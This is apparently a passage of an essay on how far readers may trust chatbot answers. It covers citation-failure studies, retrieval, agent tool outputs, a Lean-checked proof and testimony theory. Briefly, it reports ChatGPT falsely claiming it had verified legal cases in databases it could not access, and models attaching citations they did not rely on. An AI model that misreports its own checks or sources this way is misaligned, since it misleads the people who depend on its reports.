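For *HalluHard*, the test that requires models to cite sources over several turns of conversation, Fan and colleagues recorded separately whether the cited source was real and whether it supported the claim. In one of their examples, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, but said that the set covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper emphasises that the answers shouldn't change over time. Anyone who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

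When Claude Opus 4.5 answered research questions from memory, it gave a missing or wrong source for 39% of its claims. It more often cited a real source that didn't support what it attributed to it, which happened in another 45% of claims (all the claims that failed minus the first group). Fan and colleagues suggest that this happens because many web pages repeat a paper's title but few repeat its detailed contents.

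Their program for checking the claims uses a language model to read the cited page or PDF. On about 120 claims that two postgraduates also checked, the program agreed with them 97% of the time about whether the source was real and 88% of the time about whether it supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other about support 92.5% of the time. The failure rates could therefore be off by several percentage points, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

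None of this measures whether the model relied on the source. Hohensinner and colleagues note that a model's weights don't link back to its training data. When a model cites from memory, outsiders would therefore have to estimate reliance with methods like TrackStar, which need the training text. Even if the reference is correct, the model may have learned it separately from the claim.

### What fetching a document changes

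A chatbot with web search works differently. The model first generates a search query. A separate program runs the search, fetches some pages, selects the passages that look most relevant and pastes them into the prompt, the text the model is continuing. The model then calculates

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{question}, \text{passages}, \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

Fetching a source doesn't change the model's weights. If the program fetches Brekke's obituary, the model's input now includes the text "14 March". Even a model that had learned nothing about her can copy the date, and the reader can open the same page. Fetching also gives the model access to facts newer than its training, which is part of what Reynolds means by live answerability.

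But the calculation treats the passages as more text to continue from. Nothing in it forces the model to follow them, to notice that one is about a different Brekke, or to prefer a newspaper to a forum. Fan and colleagues ran two models with and without search, and these are the failure rates:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
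| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Code | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The code rates are shares of responses that contained an invented package, import or function, while the other rates are shares of claims, so the averages mix two units. For the three subjects with citations, search lowered the average rate from about 71% to 31% for Opus 4.5 and from about 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2.

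Search didn't help everywhere. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on code. Each rate is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 responses, so both differences are small enough to be chance, but neither is the large improvement one would expect if search were the whole solution.

On research questions, search made both models much better at citing sources that exist. Opus 4.5's share of missing or wrong sources fell from 39% to 7%, and GPT-5.2's from 28% to 6%. The share of claims with a real source that didn't support them fell from 45% to 23% for Opus 4.5, but hardly changed for GPT-5.2, at 47% without search and 46% with it. So for GPT-5.2, search mostly removed invented references, which readers can detect most easily, and left the real sources that don't support the claim, which take much longer to check.

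Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited papers more often, while Opus 4.5 more often cited encyclopaedic pages, which it could read. That probably explains much of the difference. If so, some of GPT-5.2's failures came from citing a paper after seeing only its title or a snippet. Both models now have successors, and a tool that can read PDFs would presumably help.

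A supported claim can still be unreliable, because the checkers compared it only with the cited page. If a website copied a mistake and lists Brekke's birthday as 11 March, a model that fetches the page and reports the date accurately would pass, even though the date is only as reliable as the website.

Researchers can test whether the model relied on a fetched document more easily than whether it relied on a passage in its training data. They can change the date in the prompt's obituary to 15 March and see whether the answer changes, which takes seconds and no retraining. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were unfaithful, meaning that the model cited a document without really using it. The model may already have an answer and attach a document that matches, which they call post-rationalisation.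 The 57% figure is a maximum from one older model, so it is evidence that the problem can be common, but not of how common it is today.

For a reader with a simple question, it may not matter whether the model relied on the page it cites. If the page supports the claim and is a good source, the reader can believe the claim because of the page. Reliance matters more for the claims the reader doesn't check. If a model bases its answers on the pages it fetches, ten good citations are some reason to expect the next one to be good too. They show less about the rest of its output if the model adds citations to answers it already had.

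A chatbot's prompt includes its own earlier answers as well as any documents, so it can copy a source that it made up earlier. Fan and colleagues found that 3 to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer came up again in later ones.

### Does passing text through a tool add anything?

This is a mild form of a problem that *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes in AI agents, which are programs that let a language model call tools and act on the results. In the paper's code example, a small model, GPT-5-mini, receives a task and calls a tool named "risk_expert". The tool passes the question to another language model, GPT-5.2, which might reply "High risk". The program adds this reply to GPT-5-mini's prompt under the label "tool", the label it would also use for a sensor reading. GPT-5-mini then recommends an action based on this reply.

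One model guessed and another treated the guess as a finding, but someone who reads the record later will see that the system consulted an expert tool. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering, by analogy with money laundering, which makes money look clean by passing it through a respectable business.

Their argument starts from a definition. A claim $P$ has warrant if a chain of reasoning connects it to observations:

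$$\text{warrant}(P) = \langle O, I \rangle$$

Here $O$ is the set of observations behind the claim, and $I$ is the set of inference rules that lead from those observations to the claim. A step strengthens the warrant only if it adds an observation or a validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation or a verified algorithm. Sending a sentence through a tool adds neither unless the tool does more than generate text. A system that treats the sentence as better warranted after such a step is therefore mistaken, and a better model behind the tool won't correct the mistake. They also prove what they call a theorem of inevitable self-licensing, which states that circular justification can't be eliminated from a system that accepts all tool results as observations and lets generated claims affect the standing of other claims. The theorem follows rather quickly from its assumptions, but they are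 right that developers commonly build agents this way.

The complaint about the label seems correct, but the claim that a second model's reply adds nothing is more doubtful. If the second model approves true claims more often than false ones, its approval makes a claim more likely to be true, just as a second doctor's agreement makes a diagnosis more likely to be right. A model that approved every claim would add nothing.

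The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA uses only generated text, so it is a fair test of whether such text can help justify a claim. Passing the check multiplied the odds that an answer was right by roughly 2.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only by about 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.5. Answers that passed therefore deserved more trust than before, even though no tool had gathered outside evidence.

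Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that we know this only because Kalai and colleagues graded the answers against a key, which is an observation. That is true, and it suggests a better version of their rule. A generated verdict adds as much support as its track record shows, and a system that doesn't know the track record should give the verdict no weight. Romanchuk and Bondar instead propose marking all language model output as weak, whatever the subject, which would again treat "Paris" and "3 July" as equally weak.

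### Tools that observe and tools that compute

Romanchuk and Bondar exempt two kinds of tool. *Observers*, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. *Computations*, such as sorting or filtering, derive results from observations by fixed rules. They hold that an agent can properly treat the results of both as observations.

This is plainly right for a sensor. A model that recalls a typical room temperature is only guessing about this room until a thermometer reading in its prompt gives it a measurement. The timing program in Chacón Sartori's experiment was also an observer in this sense.

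A search engine or a database is less straightforward, because it returns records. A result of "born 3 July" shows that somebody entered this date, but as evidence about Brekke it is only as good as the data entry. Suppose a chatbot makes up 3 July, someone puts the date on a web page, and a search later returns the page to another chatbot. The guess now has a source, even though every tool has worked correctly. Sorting tools into kinds wouldn't catch this, because the guess became a source when it was put on the web page, so somebody has to check where the page got the date.

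Computation has the opposite strength and weakness. Language models make mistakes when they multiply long numbers in a single step, but they can write a short program and have a tool run it. The product is then as reliable as the program, even if no one has ever written that product down. But a computed result is only as well supported as its inputs. If a model computes Brekke's age from an invented birthday, the arithmetic will be correct, but the age will have no more support than the birthday. The model may also write a program that correctly answers a different question from the one asked.

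In pure mathematics, a computation can completely justify its result if it correctly applies valid rules, because its inputs are axioms and definitions rather than facts about the world that could be wrong.

### A proof that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Bernhard Riemann had proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

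$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers $s$ for which the sum itself doesn't settle on a value. The hypothesis is that whenever $\zeta(s) = 0$, apart from some well-understood cases at the negative even numbers, the real part of $s$ is exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

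Any recent model's training text would have contained much evidence for the Riemann hypothesis. Computers had checked trillions of zeros, and all lay where Riemann expected. Most mathematicians thought the hypothesis was true but wouldn't state it as fact, much as people hesitate to say that a lottery ticket will lose. None of the text contained a proof. It entailed the hypothesis only in the sense that it contained the axioms of mathematics. Whether those axioms count as support depends on how good at mathematics we imagine the reader to be.

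We don't need to decide, because the proof came in a form that doesn't depend on the corpus. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. Lean builds proofs much as justification logic combines reasons, by applying a proof of "if $F$ then $G$" to a proof of $F$. A comparatively small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows the rules, all the way back to the axioms. If a model invents a false lemma, it can't supply a proof that the kernel accepts, however confident its prose is.

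The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). (Mathlib is the shared mathematics library that Lean's users maintain.) In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, reports that computer checks confirmed both this proof and a shorter, 76,000-line version posted on 25 November.

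Here it no longer matters what produced the claim. Perhaps Claude arrived at some steps through something like insight, others by imitating old papers, and others by trying variations until one passed. Lehrer's lawyer came to believe in his client's innocence through tarot cards, and philosophers dispute whether he knows the client is innocent. But a colleague who reads the lawyer's sound proof can accept the conclusion without having an opinion about the cards. In the same way, the Lean proof can give everyone a reason to accept the hypothesis, including people who think Claude has no beliefs.

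Even with a check like this, people have to trust the kernel, which is why independent checks are valuable, and make sure that the proof doesn't rely on an extra axiom. They also have to confirm that the theorem in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement that resembles it. That is manageable, since the statement takes only a few lines, however long the proof is. The certificate covers only that statement. If a chatbot then explains in English how the proof works, Lean hasn't checked the explanation, which could be as wrong as the one about cache misses.

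## What may a reader believe on a model's word?

Very few generated claims come with a Lean certificate. Usually a reader has only the answer, and has to decide whether to believe it without knowing what the training text contained or how the model used it.

A reader's justification for believing a claim can be better or worse than the claim's support. Suppose Tom asks a chatbot for Solveig Brekke's birthday, and it gives 14 March because of her obituary. Tom believes anything a computer tells him and would have accepted 3 July just as readily, so his belief is badly founded even though the claim has good support. Una has tested another chatbot on the birthdays of 200 organ builders, and it got 198 right. This time it guesses, giving her 3 July. The claim has no support, but Una has good reason to believe it.

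### Trust by default, or only for a reason

Philosophers call being told something "testimony", and they disagree about what justifies a hearer in believing it. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, illustrates the dispute with two reports of a road closure. In the first, a friend who has always been honest and well informed tells you that the main road is closed. In the second, a new neighbour you know nothing about tells you the same thing.

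Reductionists hold that you need positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, so you are justified in believing the friend but not the neighbour. They usually trace the view to David Hume, who thought we trust witnesses because we have found that the facts usually match their reports. Anti-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that you may believe both unless you have a defeater. Reid thought people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them.

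Children are a problem for reductionism because they learn a great deal from parents and teachers before they can assess them. The usual objection to anti-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. Elizabeth Fricker gives the example of an anonymous blogger on an anonymous website. You have no reason to distrust this person, because you know nothing about them, but it would be rash to believe them. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson reply that default trust is reasonable only for hearers who stay alert to signs of trouble. Jennifer Lackey combines the two views by requiring both that the testimony be reliable and that the hearer have some positive reason to accept it.

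The case for default trust is weaker for a chatbot than for a neighbour. Reid based his case on a human tendency to tell the truth, whereas pretraining only trains a model to predict text. Christopher Insole argues that hearers must be entitled to trust speakers without confirming that they are trustworthy, because hearers generally can't confirm this and yet plainly learn from what people tell them. But anyone can test how trustworthy a chatbot is by asking it a thousand questions. And a reader who has heard that chatbots invent references already has a reason not to trust any reference a chatbot gives from memory.

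DuVall suspects that a reader who knows how models work always has a defeater, a reason not to believe what the model says, because no one would choose to trust a process that picks words by their probability. That seems too strong, since the same process also produces correct answers, such as "Paris" for the capital of France.

### Testifier, instrument or neither

All this assumes that a chatbot is the kind of thing that can give testimony. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that it isn't. When a student tells you that they come from Vermont, you take for granted that they know where they come from and are being sincere. A chatbot has no beliefs in the usual sense, so it can be neither knowledgeable nor sincere. (The dispute over whether models assert anything bears on this too.)

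People nonetheless believe machines all the time. If a shop's website lists a product as out of stock, Magnus believes it and doesn't ask whether the website is sincere. You may believe a thermometer reading if you have evidence that the thermometer works, and what we might call the instrument view treats a chatbot's answer the same way. The sociologist Harry Collins warns against treating an instrument as a participant in human knowledge without a good reason that you could explain. Magnus adapts this into a rule that you shouldn't trust a chatbot unless you can explain why you should.

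Unlike a thermometer, however, a chatbot has no known range within which its error stays about the same. Its error rate can go from nearly zero to nearly 100% between one question and the next.

Others look for a third category. Ori Freiman calls beliefs acquired from chatbots "technology-based" to distinguish them from beliefs based on testimony. Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, suggests that we can at least learn from a chatbot's answer what many people say on a topic, which is useful if those people are diverse and their views cohere. This works for the Battle of Hastings but not for the claim that Brekke was born on 3 July, because nobody ever said that. The reader can't tell which kind of answer they have.

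In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new categories help much. Bell accepts that current models probably lack the intentions that testimony requires, but proposes reasoning about them *as if* they were human testifiers, much as scientists reason about one thing by analogy with another.

Imagine a language model as a man at a library desk who knows capital cities very well but makes up birthdays, and uses the same tone for both. Whatever we call him, we would want to know which subjects he is good on. But if we caught him inventing a birthday, we would conclude that he was dishonest and stop trusting him about capitals too. That inference is much weaker for a language model, because its invented birthdays are poor evidence about its accuracy on capitals.

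DuVall answers the thermometer comparison by saying that people treat chatbots as testifiers, so we should assess them as testifiers. People's habits can't settle whether they are right to trust a chatbot. In practice, though, a reductionist and someone who holds the instrument view would both ask the reader for evidence that the chatbot is reliable on this kind of question.

### The usual signs of a good source

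Magnus considers five ways in which people judge unfamiliar sources and argues that none of them works well for chatbots.

Magnus argues that readers can't rely on a chatbot's authority as a source, because it has no concern for the truth and represents only what people write, not the world they write about. This is the weakest of the five arguments, since models have some internal signals that distinguish questions they can answer correctly from those they can't.

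The argument about style is much better. A person who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people tend to pick up a subject's language while learning it. A language model can acquire the language without the knowledge, so writing that sounds expert is no longer a sign that the writer knows the subject.

Checking whether an answer is plausible can help a reader reject it, but it isn't enough to justify accepting it. Magnus once got an answer from ChatGPT stating that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis is named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Anyone can see that this is wrong, because the last two names don't match. Most invented answers are harder to spot. An invented birthday, for example, can look just as plausible as the real one.

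Readers can also test a source on things they already know. (Magnus calls this "calibration", though not in the usual sense of matching probabilities to success rates.) This works fairly well with a person, because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where yours does. When Magnus asked ChatGPT directly about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it answered that it had no information. When he first asked about inductive risk, a related and much-discussed topic, it often answered well and then produced several paragraphs about the thesis, many of them terrible. Those exchanges date from 2023, and newer models may do better. A more lasting problem is that readers can test a model only on what they know, which tends to be what many other people have written about. Such tests will usually make a model look more reliable than it is on the questions readers need to ask.

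The last method is to consult several sources. Asking three times exposed the guesses about Kalai's birthday, so Magnus is too pessimistic in thinking that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that users who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, though people who ask a second chatbot may be more careful in general. This method can't catch an error that the chatbots share, perhaps because they learned it from the same websites.

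### Track records by subject

Magnus also argues that it makes no sense to give a single figure for how reliable chatbots are. The figure would vary with the chatbot, the topic and the wording of the question, and the company may change the model between conversations.

We can accept this and still keep a separate record of a model's accuracy in each subject. If a model has answered many organic chemistry questions correctly, as in an example of DuVall's, it will probably answer the next one correctly too. A chemist can check the answers, and a layperson can ask a chemist to check them. Such a record replaces the signs that Magnus rejects, and it doesn't depend on how an answer sounds.

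A convincing record takes more questions than most people would ask. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has only a 4% chance of getting 30 questions right in a row:

$$0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$$

Thirty correct answers in a row are fairly good evidence that a model's error rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 in a row. The test questions also have to resemble the ones the reader will ask, including obscure ones, and the record may no longer apply once the company replaces the model.

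DuVall includes track records in a list of eleven signs of credible expertise and finds that a model could have eight of the eleven, including agreement with the consensus, approval by other experts and consistency. DuVall concludes that a model can be a credible expert in a field but not a credible ordinary testifier. This combination is odd because we would normally trust a physicist about the weather outside as well as about quantum mechanics.

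Part of the argument rests on one of Lackey's conditions, that the hearer is in a suitable environment. In her example, Marvin asks Alfred which city he is in, and Alfred correctly says Smithville, but anyone else there would have lied. DuVall thinks a chatbot's user is in Marvin's position, because models have proved unreliable on so many topics. But whether the environment is suitable depends on which questions we group together, which is the generality problem again. Someone who asks only about capitals gets true answers, even if the same model is unreliable about birthdays.

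### One tone, two success rates

How much does it matter if a reader can't tell which kind of question they have asked? Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of a chatbot's questions concern common facts, which it gets right 99% of the time, and 30% concern rare facts, which it gets right 40% of the time. It answers them all in the same tone. The share of right answers is

$$0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.813$$

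A reader who can tell common facts from rare ones should be 99% confident in the model's answers about the common ones and shouldn't believe its answers about the rare ones on its word. Otherwise, the reader should be about 81% confident in every answer, which is too low for the common facts and about twice what it should be for the rare ones.

Now suppose that the chatbot abstains on two thirds of the rare questions that it would have got wrong. For 1,000 questions:

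| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 693 | 7 | 0 | 99% |
| Rare facts, always answering | 120 | 180 | 0 | 40% |
| Rare facts, sometimes abstaining | 120 | 60 | 120 | 67% |
| All questions, always answering | 813 | 187 | 0 | 81% |
| All questions, sometimes abstaining | 813 | 67 | 120 | 92% |

The chatbot gives as many right answers as before, so its accuracy score doesn't change, but the reader may now be 92% confident instead of 81%. DuVall notes that people gain credibility by keeping quiet when they don't know, but thinks models can't do this because developers program them always to respond. Models do sometimes decline to answer, though, and the table shows how much a reader can gain when they do.

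A real model would also abstain on some questions it would have answered correctly. If it declined 40 such questions about rare facts, 773 of its 840 answers would be right, which is still 92%. These mistaken abstentions would leave the reader with fewer answers, but wouldn't lead the reader to trust wrong ones. Even in the better case, a third of the answers about rare facts are wrong, and the reader can't tell which ones from their tone.

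### What readers go by instead

Readers seem to rely heavily on tone. Communication scientists at Radboud University found that users gave equally high ratings to an eloquent AI system that provided incorrect information and a curt one that provided correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

This comparison changes both fluency and accuracy, so the equal ratings don't mean that users ignored accuracy. If fluency had impressed them and errors hadn't bothered them, the eloquent system should have been rated higher. The university interprets the result as fluent language making up for the errors, but the ratings could also be equal if neither fluency nor accuracy affected them. The ratings also don't show whether users believed particular claims, since someone can find a chatbot credible in general and still look up the dose of a medicine.

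Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). They think that giving users ways to verify an answer may restore some scepticism. But Yazan and colleagues found that people kept relying on chatbots even when they had fact-checking tools. Some users always checked and others never did. A warm manner made people more likely to agree with incorrect answers.

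Showing the model's confidence or its sources may not solve this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Augenstein, 2026) reports an experiment with 5,151 people, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Both kinds of indicator changed people's first impressions of an answer, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. Chatbot users don't usually find out, so their first impression may be the only one they form. In the accompanying interviews and survey, people also interpreted "confidence" in many different ways.

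A reader can have a good reason to believe an answer and still believe it only because it reads well. In that case the reader, rather than the model, makes Ingrid's mistake with the black cat.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have produced the best public record of people relying on chatbots without checking. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. On 17 May 2026 Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 decisions. By 10 October the count on the same page had reached 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, as the vendor Vaquill recorded two days later. Together with two earlier counts from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), this gives:

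| Date | Cases listed | Added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | about 87 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | about 153 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | about 152 |

The list was still growing fast in 2026, but its growth was no longer accelerating. Better detection could explain some of the earlier rise. eDiscovery Today doubts this, because people would then also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This argument isn't conclusive, because a judge who suspected nothing in 2023 left no decision to find.

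Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, typically a fake citation but sometimes another kind of AI-generated argument. The count includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out allegations that no court took up, and it can't include inventions that nobody noticed. There is no figure for how many filings involved AI without trouble, so we can't work out from the count how often chatbots invent cases or how often lawyers fail to check. Totals also depend on what each tracker includes. The separate *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 in October, but it includes suspected cases along with confirmed ones.

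Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. They often can't afford a lawyer and are probably the least able to recognise a made-up case.

In the 2023 case that ended in a $5,000 fine, one of the lawyers tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. It replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not access. When the other side objected, the lawyers gave the court copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge punished the lawyers more for continuing to defend the cases than for citing them in the first place.

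### Which checks are worth making

The lawyer's check failed because it added no evidence from outside the conversation. Other checks do better, at different prices:

| Check | What it gives the reader | Where it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot whether it is sure | Almost nothing | Nowhere, on its own |
| Asking again in a new conversation | Exposes guesses that vary, but not repeated errors | Casual questions about names and dates |
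| Asking a different company's model | Somewhat more, unless both learned the same mistake | The same, when slightly more depends on the answer |
| Opening the source and finding the passage | As much justification as the source can give | References, quotations, statistics and rare facts |
| Finding a second, independent source | Protection against an error in the first | Medical, legal and financial decisions, and anything for publication |
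| Running the calculation or the code | A result as good as its inputs | Arithmetic, data and programs |

A new court rule described in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) requires filers to verify that their legal authorities exist and are cited accurately. Hicks warns that AI can also produce arguments that subtly hurt the client. The required checks won't catch those arguments, which only someone who understands the case can recognize.

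Checking a claim is worthwhile when the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the effort of checking. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, estimates that asking for the original source takes about two minutes. In our example, an answer about a common fact has a 1% chance of being wrong, so checking it is worthwhile only if an error would cause the reader more than 200 minutes of trouble. For a rare fact, with a 60% chance of error, the threshold is just over three minutes. Both figures assume that the check always finds the error.

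A reader who can recognise rare facts should concentrate on checking those. If the model never abstains, checking the 300 answers about rare facts would find 180 of the 187 errors, while checking 300 answers at random would find about 56. A reader without expertise can recognise rare facts by asking how many people are likely to have written about the matter independently, and whether the answer contains a detail that only one document would give.

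Illingworth's experience shows why precise details are a reason for suspicion. Claude summarised a paper that Illingworth had co-written and reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops and contained neither that figure nor anything about memory. Illingworth noticed the error only from having co-written the paper, and observes that a number like 27% makes a sentence feel as though somebody has checked it.

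Magnus asks why anyone who is going to consult traditional sources should also consult a chatbot. A chatbot can help when something is hard to find but easy to check. It can suggest the name of a half-remembered novel, a court decision on an unusual point or the cause of a fault in a program, and the reader can then confirm it in a minute or two. It helps much less with Brekke's birthday, because the reader would have to find the obituary either way.
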